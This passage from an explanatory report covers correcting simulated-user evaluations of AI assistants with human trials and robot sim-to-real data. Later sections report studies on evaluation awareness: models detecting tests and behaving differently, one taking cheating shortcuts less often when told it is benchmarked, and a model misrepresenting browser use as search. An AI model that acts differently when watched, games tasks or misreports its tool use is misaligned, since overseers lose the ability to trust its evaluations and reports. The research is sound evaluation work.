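The simulated mean may be too high or too low, and the paired tasks show by how much. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which applies the method to simulated survey answers, gives two conditions. Both sets of tasks must be random samples from the same population, and the simulated user must not depend on the data used for the correction. The second condition is the same separation of tuning and judging data. If the engineer in the earlier example had calculated the correction from the 200 tasks used for adjustment, it would have been zero, and the remaining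 8-point error would have stayed in the estimate.

When the two samples are independent, the variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

In a hypothetical example, simulated users succeed in 75% of 2,000 runs. On 200 paired tasks, people succeed 64% of the time and simulated users 76%. The correction is 64 − 76 = −12 percentage points, which lowers the estimate of people's success rate from 75% to 63%. The precision of this estimate depends on how often people and simulated users get the same result on the same task. The table shows two possible levels of agreement, both with these success rates.

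| Outcome of the 200 paired tasks | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 118 | 126 |
| Only the simulated user succeeds | 34 | 26 |
| Only the person succeeds | 10 | 2 |
| Both fail | 38 | 46 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |

Y − f is 0 when the outcomes agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so fewer disagreements mean a smaller variance. The 200 human trials alone would give an estimate of 64% with a standard error of 3.4 points. At a correlation of 0.5, adding the 2,000 simulated runs doesn't reduce that error. At 0.7, the estimate is as precise as one from about 320 human trials. With no correlation, the standard error would rise to 4.6 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the simulation.

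At a correlation of 0.7, running ten times as many simulations would lower the standard error only from 2.7 points to 2.5, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 paired tasks.

Simulated runs reduce the number of human trials needed only when their results rise and fall with people's from task to task. A simulated user that meets this condition can be useful even if its average is 12 points too high, but if it fails on different tasks from people, it can be useless despite an exactly correct average. In the health study by Bean and colleagues, people did no better on scenarios where simulated patients often named a relevant condition, so simulation would have reduced the need for human trials only slightly, if at all.

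*PPI++* (2023) makes the method safer by giving the simulated results a weight, λ:

estimate = (mean of Y) + λ · (mean of f over the N runs − mean of f over the paired tasks)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human trials. The method chooses λ from the data, giving the simulated trials more weight when the correlation is higher. In the example, the best weights are about 0.5 and 0.7, which reduce the standard errors to 3.0 and 2.5 points. The 200 human trials then give the same precision as about 260 or 360 would without simulation. If the simulated and human outcomes were unrelated, λ would be close to 0 and the developer would get the result of the human trials alone.

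Real correlations may be lower. For individual tutoring conversations, Dou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between simulated and human ratings, even with user profiles. If simulated and human success rates were correlated no more strongly than that, 200 human trials combined with simulated ones would be about as precise as 227 human trials alone. That gain might not justify building a simulator, but a company that already has one for screening would get it at little extra cost.

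### Simulated and physical robot trials

Robotics researchers have used the same correction to run fewer physical trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) evaluates two programs that controlled a robot arm without a human operator. The arm had to pick up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. The team collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a virtual model of each so that every physical trial had a simulated counterpart.

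A single simulated run predicts a single physical run poorly, because a tiny change in the starting position can turn a success into a failure. For each physical starting position, the team therefore ran the simulation from 20 slightly different positions and averaged the scores. Developers of assistants could similarly run each task several times with a simulated user and use the average score as f.

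| Program and starting positions | Correlation | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Trained on seven objects, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Trained on seven objects, three positions | −0.05 | None |

(Each row uses 60 paired trials, and the savings are averages over repeated random samples of the data.)

The last two rows use the same program and simulator, except that one of them leaves out the hardest starting position. The robot succeeded more often from the other three positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. A developer therefore can't measure the correlation once and assume it will hold for other tasks. Once an assistant rarely fails, simulated users may no longer help to predict its failures.

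Badithela and colleagues took most of their additional virtual objects from an online library, so the simulated and physical objects were not really random samples from one population. They removed library objects with no counterpart in the physical collection, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to delicate manipulation tasks and randomly chooses which simulated setups to repeat on a physical robot.

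When a company tests an assistant with people, it can easily fail to choose the tasks at random. Suppose 80% of its tasks are easy and 20% are hard, and simulated success is 5 points too high on the easy ones and 25 points too high on the hard ones. The right correction is 9 points (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25). If the company follows the advice to include both kinds and gives people equal numbers of each, it would get 15 points instead. It can keep the equal numbers as long as it chooses tasks at random within each group and weights the groups by their share of all tasks.

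### What the correction leaves out

The correction applies to the average result for the people, tasks and assistant in the human trial. If all 200 participants speak Standard American English, the correction can't show how well the assistant will work for speakers of African American Vernacular English, whose success rate was 11 percentage points lower in the study by Seshadri and colleagues. Including a few people from each group isn't enough. A success rate measured with 20 people has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a trial could easily miss a difference of that size.

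Rare harms are even harder to find. If nothing serious goes wrong in 200 human trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A company would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in 10,000. Developers usually look for such harms by trying to provoke them, which can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen.

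A human trial that lasts one conversation also can't show how people change over weeks. Some people flying with the drone-landing assistant became careless after only a few landings. A customer who has had ten correct refunds may stop checking the amounts and miss the first mistake. A company has to follow the same customers through a limited release to see this change.

A developer also cannot reuse an old correction for a substantially different assistant. People may change how they behave with the new assistant, as they did with robot arms, while simulated users may not, so the new assistant needs its own paired trials.

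Finally, Y is only as realistic as the human trial. When paid participants play customers in a simulated shop, the correction removes the user gap but not the setting gap. A limited release has real customers and a real database, but it can also miss rare harms. If a harm occurs on average once in 10,000 conversations, there is a 37% chance that it never appears in 10,000 conversations.

### Assistants that recognise a test

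The robots that slid along virtual walls adapted to a quirk of their simulator without detecting that they were in a simulation, but a language model may be able to detect from the conversation that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. They measured how often a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major developers scored higher than its predecessors. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

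Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, not whether they think about tests unprompted or act differently because of them. Evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that made models more or less aware of being tested. In one, this changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little or no effect on the models' answers.

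Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. An agent that treats a test as a measure of persistence, for example, might continue despite a warning that would stop it in real use.

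The effect may be changing as models improve. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7% of attempts. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

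Developers have begun to measure for themselves how often their models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the records from one safety audit, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 had recognised a test and that this had influenced a choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, so readers can't tell which way to adjust the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

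Most of this evidence concerns safety and cheating, not how often an assistant books the right flight. But if recognising a test also affects how well the assistant does its tasks, prediction-powered inference won't remove the error. People in a human trial usually use the same simulated shop and follow the same written instructions as the simulated customers, so the assistant may recognise both as tests. The difference between their results would then not measure how the assistant performs in real use. A developer could remove the obvious signs of a test from some tasks and see whether the success rate changes, but a limited release is a more direct check.

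### Replayed conversations and simulated users at AI companies

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that needs no simulated users. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Automatic graders then count how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tool use. Because the user's messages are all real, the test is also hard for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all standard tests.

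Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the forecasts with what happened after several GPT-5 models came out. Where the rate of a behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted an increase or decrease 92% of the time. A standard set of prompts that had caused trouble before did so 54% of the time. (Both figures cover only the kinds of behaviour that the standard prompts test.)

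The rates themselves were harder to predict. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is good for rare events, but one was much further off. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For GPT-5.4, replay was also no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would not change from the previous model, though it was usually more accurate where they had changed a lot.

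Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live product, which is a setting gap. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 included an improvement to the method made after the model's release, but they finalized those forecasts before looking at the real rates.

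Replay is especially difficult when a model uses tools, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulator the original session, the code files, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

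Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method with public conversations. The team replayed 100,000 of them from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and 63.9% of the time correctly predicted which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing.

Replay shows how a new model responds to what people wrote to an old one, but not what they would write next, just as recordings of people steering a robot arm without help don't show how they would steer with it. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Old conversations also can't contain uses that only a more capable model makes possible. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and continues to use tests in which people try to make the model misbehave.

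Anthropic relies more on simulated users. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of its main alignment test, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 written scenarios. An "investigator" model plays the user and makes up the tools' results. Unlike a real user, it can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A separate model then scores the behaviour. The audit is more a search for problems than a forecast of how often they will occur. Alongside the audit, a June 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) lists reports from pilot use and monitoring of use inside Anthropic.

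In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described a test of how well a version of the model without the usual refusals could run an online influence campaign aimed at simulated people. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared too easy to separate strong models and partly because the targets were simulated.
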